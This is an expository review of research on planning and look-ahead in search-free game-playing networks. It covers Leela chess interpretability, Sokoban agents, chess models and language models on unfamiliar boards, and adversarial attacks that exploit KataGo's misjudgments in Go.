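Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in the 15-layer Leela network that finds the knight sacrifice on g6. The network holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer, so researchers can find out which squares matter at which layer. In the example, the knight moves to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and the rook gives checkmate on h4 with the third half-move. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should have an unusually large influence on its choice of first move.

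The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve, and kept only those the full network solved, which left about 22,500. The results therefore describe difficult positions in which the network succeeds. They don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or what happens inside it when it fails.

In the first test, the researchers copied activations from one position into another. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn, that made the network rate the correct move much lower. They picked changes that hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would probably not show up using simple rules of thumb. Then they ran the original board through the network again, replacing the activations of a single square at a single layer with those from the altered board.

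Replacing the layer 10 activations on the landing square of the third half-move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square would have cut it only to about 37%.

In the second test, they disabled a single link between two squares. A transformer passes information between squares through *attention heads*, and one head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this link to zero changes one number out of about 1.5 million. In over 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, far more than the effect of disabling the head's 4,095 other links together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the information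 probably has other routes too.

The team also found heads whose links follow the moves of a particular piece, such as 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart. When the third half-move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, so the network could no longer use those heads to work out what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the right piece had an effect of at least the same size 60% of the time.

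The third test used a *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of another network's activations. The probe was 92% accurate at predicting the player's next move after the opponent's reply. A similar probe on a network with random weights was only 15% accurate, so the first probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the other two tests show that the information found here affects the network's choice. Together, the tests are good evidence that the network represents future moves, but weaker evidence that it works them out from how the pieces move. It could also recognise a whole combination, including the follow-up, much as a chess master recognises a smothered mate. The heads for particular pieces suggest that the network does more than recognise combinations, because they can apply to pieces on any square.

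### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh half-move, their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven half-moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

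The stronger Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested solved more than half of the checkmates in five moves, which end on the ninth half-move. A network may therefore not need to represent a whole line of moves to find the first one.

Cruz also found that the look-ahead depends heavily on the kind of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three half-moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The same head also played a part in the fifth and seventh half-moves, so the network seems to reuse some of the same components for more distant moves. But unlike a tree search, it apparently doesn't treat every kind of position in the same way.

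Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per position. Cruz found evidence, on a set of 609 puzzles, that the network considers more than one. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative. This is closer to search, which compares lines, but it doesn't prove that the network compares their outcomes. A network that ranked first moves by how promising they looked would also switch to its second choice when something disrupted the first.

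### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same network in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), and in a 2026 revision they also examined puzzles it fails to solve. To see which move the network favours partway through its computation, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the intermediate result to the part that outputs move probabilities.

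In a tournament between these intermediate policies, most of the playing strength appeared late. Counting layers from 0, the policy after layer 11 had an Elo rating of 1117, the one after layer 13 had 1670, and the full network, which has one more layer, had 2268. The last layer therefore adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary games.

In some puzzles, however, the late layers discard the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move was the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position before that move, so it could find the rest of the combination once the first move had been played.

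Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of these puzzles. The correct first move is almost always a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. Every other move leaves Black at least four pawns behind, according to Stockfish. The probabilities of five moves develop as follows:

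| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check (forces mate) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2, check | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

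The correct move has the highest probability from layer 0 onward, but its early lead is little evidence of looking ahead. At layer 0, the queen's four possible captures share 98% of the probability, so the network seems to favour captures in general.

The change at layer 12 is more informative because this layer contains the head that carries information back from future moves. Here the mating capture becomes clearly more probable than the other queen captures. The last two layers then reverse the result, and the network retreats its queen to c8, a move that had little probability in earlier layers. The look-ahead still affects the output, since the mating move's final probability fell further, from 5.8% to 1.0%, when the researchers disabled the link in layer 12.

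The same holds for many other forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on these puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved ones, though probes read out the third half-move less accurately (up to 79%, compared with 90%). By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that suited the swapping test.

They conclude that the network computes the correct solution and then doesn't use it. This is well supported for only some of the puzzles, since a correct move can lead at an early layer just because it is a capture. In 44% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after layer 13. Look-ahead was present in 2,068 of these, and the team disabled the link in layer 12 for each one. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team disabled all the head's other links instead. Also disabling a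 similar link in layer 13 raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%.

These percentages are lower bounds, since the same information can travel by other paths. But they don't show how many of the remaining solutions came from look-ahead and how many from a general tendency to play forcing moves.

### A preference for safety

The network most likely fails on the forgotten puzzles because of how it generalised from other positions, not because training taught it to avoid the correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the forgotten puzzles through the search that produced Leela's training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network would therefore have learned to play the solution if such positions had occurred in training, but they most likely never did.

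The network's value function, which shares its layers with the policy, could often have corrected the mistake. When applied to the positions that follow a move, it preferred the one after the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. A conflict between the policy and the value function could therefore serve as a warning.

Before the move, however, the value function also fails to detect the win. In the queen example, it estimates Black's chance of winning at 1.4% in the puzzle position and 99.8% after the capture on f1.

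The team suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To measure this preference, they used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as each king's safety and each side's threats. They calculated how these scores would change, on average, if a player followed the move probabilities at each layer. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

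Next, they weakened this preference. Using 10,000 positions from computer games, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the team had used to choose the adjustment. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

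This is causal evidence that caution contributes to the failures. However, the adjustment also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles in which the correct move had never led at any layer, so it must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. It probably makes the network bolder overall, which helps because puzzles often reward bold moves. The figures also imply that forgotten solutions account for about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures in the general set, and that in most failures the correct move never led.

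Sandmann and colleagues infer that the network learned a preference that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong. Giving away a queen usually loses, so this fits the pull towards the usual answer described earlier. The positions came from real games on Lichess, with ordinary pieces and rules, and were unusual only in that playing cautiously was a mistake.

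The causal tests cover only one network, although solutions also disappeared in the other Leela networks the team examined. The team does not explain how the layers implement the preference, and the Stockfish formulas are only a stand-in for whatever the network represents.

Puzzles are also a biased sample, because their winning moves are so often ones a cautious player would reject. They don't measure how often caution loses or saves a real game for the network. Removing the preference for caution altogether might well do more harm than good, just as a Leela network became weaker in games after Miłosz and colleagues trained it on puzzle solutions.

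### Planning in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues designed Sokoban agents that learn from reward alone, so researchers can use them to test whether planning can arise without a search algorithm to copy. The agents can repeat a block of layers before each action, so researchers can also test whether more computation improves planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network holds a plan in its activations. The plan predicts the agent's later moves, and altering it changes what the agent does. Each time the network repeats its recurrent block, the plan gets closer to the moves the agent finally makes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced part of the mechanism and found that some sets of activations represent how strongly the agent tends to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

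Extra computation helps, though only modestly. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the agent solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first view of the level ten times before it had to act. The agent sometimes creates a similar delay itself by moving in a loop back to where it started before making an irreversible push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during these loops than at other times, which suggests it uses them to improve the plan. A chess network that chooses each move in a single forward pass can't add computation in this way.

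But planning doesn't seem to require repetition. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report evidence of planning in Sokoban agents with and without the extra repetitions, and in an agent with a more conventional network. They also found such evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man. So a network can form a plan in one run through its layers, and further runs can refine it.

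This planning can help in novel situations only if it works outside the levels used in training. Guez and colleagues found that their agents could cope with different numbers of boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues got the core of their network to handle levels much larger than any it had trained on. The core applies the same operations at every square, so it can run on a bigger board, but the researchers had to use probes to read the moves from its activations.

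This is some of the best evidence that learned planning can extend beyond the training distribution. But the new levels differed only in size, and walls, boxes and pushes worked exactly as before. The agent also needed the researchers' probes to turn its plan into moves on the larger levels. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an agent with a general design can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

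It is also unclear whether the Sokoban agents search in the sense of comparing alternative plans. Taufeeque and colleagues consider their evidence compatible with search, but also with a network that keeps improving a single plan using rules of thumb.

### How internal look-ahead differs from search

These results suggest that a forward pass does more than recognize patterns, so intuition and search are less distinct in networks than they sound. When a network performs well without search, that doesn't show that intuition can work without looking ahead, because the network may have learned during training to do some of that internally.

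But the network's other preferences can override its internal look-ahead, which they can't do to a search result. When Leela's full program reaches a checkmate in its search tree, it scores the line as a certain win without using the network, so a general preference for keeping the queen can't change that score. Inside the network, the same checkmate is only one influence on the move probabilities, and in the queen example stronger influences outweighed it. This is a particular weakness in unusual positions, because a player needs look-ahead most when the usual preferences favor the wrong move.

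A search program can apply a new rule immediately, but the network's look-ahead relies on heads that learned how the pieces move and on an input that marks which squares a piece could reach from each square. If a knight began to move differently, the knight heads would presumably keep connecting the old squares until the network was trained on the new game.

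## What happens when a search-free network meets unfamiliar positions or rules?

Nearly all the results so far come from ordinary chess, on boards much like those in the training data. Testing a network on an unfamiliar kind of position is hard because half a billion training positions include at least a few of almost every kind. One solution is to remove one kind of position from the data before training, then test the network on it.

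### A network with gaps in its training

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* describes such an experiment. The team started with the positions published by Ruoss and colleagues and removed every board with extra pieces, such as a second queen gained when a pawn reached the far end. They also removed boards on which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. This left about 525 million positions.

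They trained a transformer on these to predict Stockfish's preferred move. It had the same design and size as the largest DeepMind network, with 270 million parameters. The network gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the team took the most probable one, legal or not. They could therefore measure separately whether the network's moves were legal and whether they were good.

The team tested the network on six sets of unfamiliar boards. Three contained material of the removed kinds, one of them as puzzles. Two consisted of starting positions with a shuffled back rank, one set following the Chess960 rules and the other allowing any order. The last contained boards of knights and rooks, which the team designed to find where the network would fail.

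| Boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
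| Back rank in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

### Obeying the rules

The network rarely chose illegal moves, even on boards unlike any in its training data. On the boards of knights and rooks, 90% of its moves were legal. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random pick from the 1,968 possible moves would be legal only 1.5% of the time. A knight moves the same way however many knights are on the board, and the network seems to have learned this as a general rule.

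The network made four illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by trying to move a *pinned* piece, one that can't move because doing so would expose its own king to attack. In one case, moving the black queen to g2 would have been checkmate, except that it opened a line from White's queen to Black's king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually handled pins correctly, but a program that generates moves from the rules would never make this mistake.

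### Choosing a good move

The other columns are harder to interpret because the sets differ in how many good moves a position offers. A puzzle normally has only one, but in ordinary positions several moves may be about equally good. This is why the network matched Stockfish less often in ordinary positions than in puzzles, though both sets were familiar. Even the version of Stockfish that the team used matched an earlier version's recorded choices on only about 63% of ordinary boards, so the network's 56.3% is close to the highest rate that anyone could expect.

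Starting positions are an extreme case because they have at most 20 legal moves, many of them reasonable. The network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time in Chess960, compared with about 5% for a random legal move. Its 88.8% for the top ten is less impressive than it looks, because a random legal move would be in the top ten about half the time.

On the boards with extra pieces, the network's low agreement with Stockfish is probably worse than it looks. Of the 1,000 boards, 181 had only one or two legal moves and 457 had fewer than ten, so a player choosing legal moves at random would match Stockfish on at least 14% of them. The network matched it on 30.5%. But agreement doesn't measure how bad the other moves were. A player with three queens can often win in several ways, and a slower win counts as a disagreement just as a blunder does.

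The puzzles give the fairest comparison, since each puzzle in both sets has one right answer. The network found the first move almost as often in unfamiliar puzzles as in familiar ones, and it solved the whole sequence in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the familiar ones. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions on average, which may have made them easier. An extra queen does not change how checkmate works, so much of what the network had learned still applied.

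The network's first moves in Chess960 varied less than Stockfish's. It pushed the c- or d-pawn two squares in 72% of the starting positions, while Stockfish did so in 28%. This looks like the pull towards the usual answer, although the habit may do little harm, as was the case for people in Chess960.

Strategy may transfer less well than rules, because a small change in the rules can alter which strategies are good. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan gave game-playing agents different combinations of strategic preferences and had them compete in seven chess variants. Six of the 11 features they measured helped in some variants and hurt in others. The most important feature also changed in five of the seven variants. A network can thus correctly apply every rule it has learned and still choose the wrong moves.

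### Whole games under changed conditions

The filtered network also played three tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games for each pair. The first was in standard chess, the second in Chess960, and the third in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the opponents in that tournament were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a derivative that supports chess variants.

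| Player | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| Search-free network | 88 | −110 | −350 |

Ratings in each tournament average zero, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful. The network was 115 points ahead of Stockfish level 2 in standard chess but 124 points behind it in Chess960. Under the Elo formula, its expected score against that opponent falls from about 66% to about 33%. The gaps between the Stockfish versions hardly changed. For example, level 4 was 232 points ahead of level 2 in standard chess and 226 points ahead in Chess960.

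In the Chess960 tournament, a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so poor first moves can't explain why the network did worse there than in standard chess. The standard games began from well-known openings, which lead to positions that are common in the training data.

In Horde the network came last, with 76 wins in 500 games. The team was surprised that it could win at all, especially as Black, where checkmate is no longer the aim. It won somewhat more often as Black. The study's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table implies 45, plus 31 as White, for a total of 76. Black has an advantage in Horde, winning about 61% of the games between the engines. Nearly the same share of the network's wins (59%) came as Black, so its better results with Black are little evidence that it adapted to the new aim.

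### Why the Lichess ratings hardly changed

On Lichess, the same network seemed to lose no strength in Chess960. Its rating was 1571, compared with 1550 in bullet, the fastest form of standard chess. In Horde, its rating was only 1178. The team suggests that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, and so lose about as much in Chess960 as the network does. A chess engine that searches calculates in the same way from any starting position.

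The smallest DeepMind network's results fit this explanation. Ruoss and colleagues gave its Lichess blitz rating as 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, where it played against bots. They concluded that the change was too large for their models to handle. Most strong chess bots search, so a network that can't rely on its experience would be at a particular disadvantage against them. Salant and colleagues found that people prefer remembered moves, which also fits the explanation, though their study covers only the first move.

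However, the two Lichess ratings are poor evidence for the explanation because the opponents were so different. People were the opponents in only 14% of the network's standard bullet games, compared with 57% of its Chess960 games. The average opponent was rated 1572 in bullet and 2041 in Chess960. Lichess also rates Chess960 separately, so 1571 there may not mean the same strength as 1571 in bullet.

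The network scored 30% in its Chess960 games. If all its opponents had been rated 2041, that score would imply a rating of about 1890, more than 300 points above the one it received. The opponents probably ranged widely in strength, in which case their average rating is of little use for estimating the network's. Each list has only 100 games, so a fair test would need the same people to play the network in both games.

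### What the tournaments leave open

The experiment doesn't show that search caused Stockfish's steadier results, because Stockfish also differs from the network in its evaluation function and training. Adding search to the same network and repeating the tournament would show how much of the loss search can recover, but the researchers did not do this. The ratings are also relative, so they would look the same if every version of Stockfish had become weaker by an equal amount in Chess960.

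The network was also weak by the standards of search-free chess. Its Lichess blitz rating was 1493, while the largest DeepMind network, which had the same number of parameters and was trained on nearly the same positions, reached 2895 against people. Predicting Stockfish's move is a poorer training target than scoring every move, but the difference Ruoss and colleagues measured is too small to explain a 1,400-point gap. The network also failed to win some games because it repeated positions. A better policy might lose less strength in Chess960, though the smallest DeepMind network, which was much stronger in standard chess, also lost a great deal.

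Rare illegal moves are a further complication. In the tournaments, 0.08% of the network's moves were illegal in standard chess, 0.64% in Chess960 and 4.04% in Horde. Their effect depends on the scoring. If a program replaces an illegal move with the most probable legal one, they cost little. If an illegal move forfeits the game, even a low rate matters, because the chance of at least one in a game of 40 moves is

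1 − (1 − 0.0064)^40 ≈ 23%

in Chess960, compared with 3% in standard chess and 81% in Horde. In that case, forfeits could account for about a third of the fall in the network's score from 61% to 36% in Chess960. In Horde they could account for nearly all its losses, and its last place would say almost nothing about strategy.

### Language models on random boards

General-purpose language models, which learned chess from text, have had much more trouble with the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked several models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were opening positions that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the rest, the researchers put both kings and up to ten random pieces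 per side on random squares.

With reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of those with random moves and 51.6% of those with random pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though nearly half of its illegal moves were answers in an invalid format. The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues regard this increase as their strongest evidence that the models had not learned the rules in a general form.

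They also measured, in pawns, how much each move worsened the position, and counted an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. The GPT-5 figures below are calculated from their published averages and percentage changes.

| Average loss per move, in pawns | Familiar | Random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
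| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Even when illegal moves are excluded, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose moves no better than a random player's on the boards with random pieces. But these boards may be harder to play. The search program Leela, with two seconds per position, lost between 0.04 and 0.54 pawns on average, depending on the set of positions. This fourteenfold difference is close to the sixteenfold difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Legality is the better measure here because, unlike average loss and agreement with Stockfish, it doesn't depend on how difficult a position is to play.

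Written reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by 77% in familiar positions, 85% after random moves and 65% with random pieces, where GPT-5 also wrote the most. Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But measured in pawns, the gain was by far the largest on the boards with random pieces, where the average loss fell by 5.5. A model can also work through future moves as it writes out its reasoning, so the improvement may come partly from looking ahead.

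The filtered network, trained on hundreds of millions of positions, obeyed the rules far more often on unfamiliar boards. The choice of training positions may matter as well as their number. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models with 25 million parameters to give the best move in a position. A model trained on 13 million puzzles made legal moves in 98.5% of positions from new checkmate puzzles. Another, trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, made legal moves in 28.3% and found the right move 2.2% of the time.

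Tang calls the kind of training position a dominant factor in this difference. However, the second model trained on only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the first, and went through each one thousands of times, so it may have memorised them instead of learning the rules. Training one model on puzzles and another on the same number of game positions would separate the two explanations.

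Milder changes cause less trouble. *Game Arena* (2026) had language models play from 20 different openings instead of the usual starting position, and found no significant change in their rankings. This is unsurprising because the openings were all popular and consisted of only one move by each side.

### When the usual best move is a blunder

Atomic chess makes familiar patterns misleading, whereas a random board only removes them. It uses the pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but a capture also makes the adjacent pieces explode. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti selected 200 positions in which the best move under standard rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They gave these positions to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under both sets of rules and measured how much each chosen move reduced the chance of winning.

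The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Performance collapsed when the researchers left the new rule out of the instructions, so the models were using it to some extent. The effect was no longer visible in a comparison that included positions without this conflict.

The selection makes the result a worst case rather than an estimate of how well these models play atomic chess. Mistakes may also do more damage in atomic chess, because one capture can remove several pieces. This would raise the ratio even for a player who understood both games equally well.

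Co and Konuganti found separate evidence in the models' written reasoning, where a model sometimes correctly worked out that a move would fail under the atomic rule and then played it anyway. The forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected show a similar fault in a chess network. The mechanisms may well differ, since one failure occurs in written text and the other inside a single forward pass. In both, though, working out a move's consequences was not enough to determine the choice.

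### Easier games and bigger boards

A weakness of most of these experiments is that the unfamiliar task may also be harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by testing agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they were trained on. The agents had learned the games from reward, and they chose each action with a trained network and no search. Their scores dropped across 15 games, under several common training methods. Agents that used a symbolic description of the game instead of raw pixels generally adapted better, but they also did notably worse on the simplified versions.

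The team also had 134 people, at least eight per game, practise the original games and then play both versions. The people adapted easily. What they knew from other games and everyday life may have helped them, and the agents had no such knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that people learn better from the same experience. But the changed games were easier, so greater difficulty can't explain the agents' failure. The researchers conclude that the agents had overfitted to the exact games they trained on.

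Networks can handle some changes well, particularly changes in board size. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) tested networks that, like the core of the Sokoban agent, can run on a board of any size. Some played very well in a new game without further training, especially when moving from a smaller board to a larger one. In other cases, earlier training on a different game made a network play worse, even after it had practised the new one. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes this work as succeeding with new board sizes and minor variants but having serious difficulty with substantially different rules.

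However, transfer between board sizes depends on the design. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how accurately language models apply a game's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were fully correct in 85% of cases for ordinary checkers and 95% for a version with new goals, but only 10% and 0% on two smaller boards. New goals don't change how the pieces move, so they should matter little in such a test, but a smaller board should not have been harder. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 25 to 30% on all three board sizes.

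Training on several versions of a game can prevent some of these failures. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) tested AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe with a block on the board. After training with the block in one place, AlphaZero won all 100 games against a minimax program. When the researchers moved the block, it lost all 100, even though it searches while it plays. Such uniform results suggest that the programs kept repeating much the same game, so the results are weaker evidence than 200 separate games would be. After training with the block in either of two places, AlphaZero won every game in both versions. The researchers think this version had learned what the block does, whereas the first had memorised its position.

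## Does adding search repair the errors of a learned policy?

Attacks on the Go program KataGo test the same network with and without search, which the tournaments in Chess960 and Horde didn't do. KataGo's network can play with no search or with millions of visits per move.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. The Go program KataGo learns and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero.

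In ordinary positions, KataGo's policy usually agrees with its search. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), the policy alone picked the same move as a 400-visit search in 74% of positions from the middle of strong amateurs' games. But the moves on which they differ matter a great deal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an earlier KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search, and that 512 visits per move add about 1,760 Elo points, which puts it far above the best human players.

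### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues kept that KataGo network fixed and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program uses its own policy to predict its opponent's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

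The team produced two attackers this way, and both play badly against other opponents. A novice on the team beat both. One also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. An attacker that beat KataGo by playing better Go would have beaten these people easily, so the two attackers must win by leading KataGo into positions it misjudges.

### Passing too early

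A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. One attacker takes a corner of the board and leaves stray stones in the areas KataGo controls. KataGo then passes as if it had already won, and the attacker ends the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo trained on, KataGo's areas don't count as territory while they contain the attacker's stones, so the attacker wins. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so this attack depends on the scoring rules.

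The attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. When the attacker predicted KataGo's search exactly instead of just its policy, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

A simple rule also stops the attack. When the team barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But another attacker learned to exploit the rule by setting up positions where passing is correct because whoever plays next in a certain area loses stones there.

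### Capturing a ring of stones

The team then trained an attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This attacker sacrifices a small group of stones, and KataGo's stones form a ring as they surround it. Over about the next hundred moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|
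| None (policy alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo used the passing rule in the first two tests but not in the last two. Without the rule, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%. Search therefore helps, but 10 million visits per move is impractical because it takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

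For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The ring itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the new position very differently.

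The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves either. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot on the Go server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. At 100,000 visits per move, KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, still lost to the expert.

### Why search corrects some errors and not others

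At each step of a simulation, MCTS follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the move's probability under the policy, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. Suppose the policy gives one move 99% and another 1%, and both start with the same average value. The search first tries the unlikely move after about 100 visits. KataGo would take somewhat longer because it initially rates untried moves a little lower.

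If the value function correctly rates the positions after a move that the policy gives a low probability as better, the move's average value rises and the search visits it more often. This is how Leela's search finds sacrifices that its policy ranks low. A few thousand visits can correct a strong policy bias if the value estimates are right.

In the ring positions, the network's evaluations are wrong in almost every position the search reaches. Suppose the search has evaluated 1,000 positions after a losing move by KataGo. The network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in 990 of them, and only the last 10, just before the capture, show a loss. The average is still 98%. Once the search finds the capture, it explores that line more and the average falls. Until then, the attacker's winning moves score as badly as its other moves, so nothing directs the search towards them.

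Search must also look many moves ahead to find the capture in time. In 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. Ten plausible moves at each of eight steps would give 100 million lines to examine.

KataGo's value estimates are as wrong in the passing attack as in the ring attack, so we can't attribute the first attack to a bad policy and only the second to a bad value function. After its last move on the board in the passing attack, KataGo estimated that it had more than a 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 135 points. It then passed and lost by 86.

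Search probably corrects this error because the game is only two passes from its end, and the program scores the final position by the rules, as with checkmate in chess. How much search a program needs therefore depends on how far ahead it must look to reach a position it can score accurately.

### Giving KataGo more time on the same positions

More search might improve KataGo's results just by making its replies harder for the attacker to predict, since the attacker predicts them from KataGo's policy alone. To rule this out, the Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team ran the search again there with more visits.

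| Visits | Winning move chosen (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

More search therefore improves KataGo's choices. But these positions came from an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to escape came two moves earlier on average in the 25 games it played with 10 million visits than in 25 games with few visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

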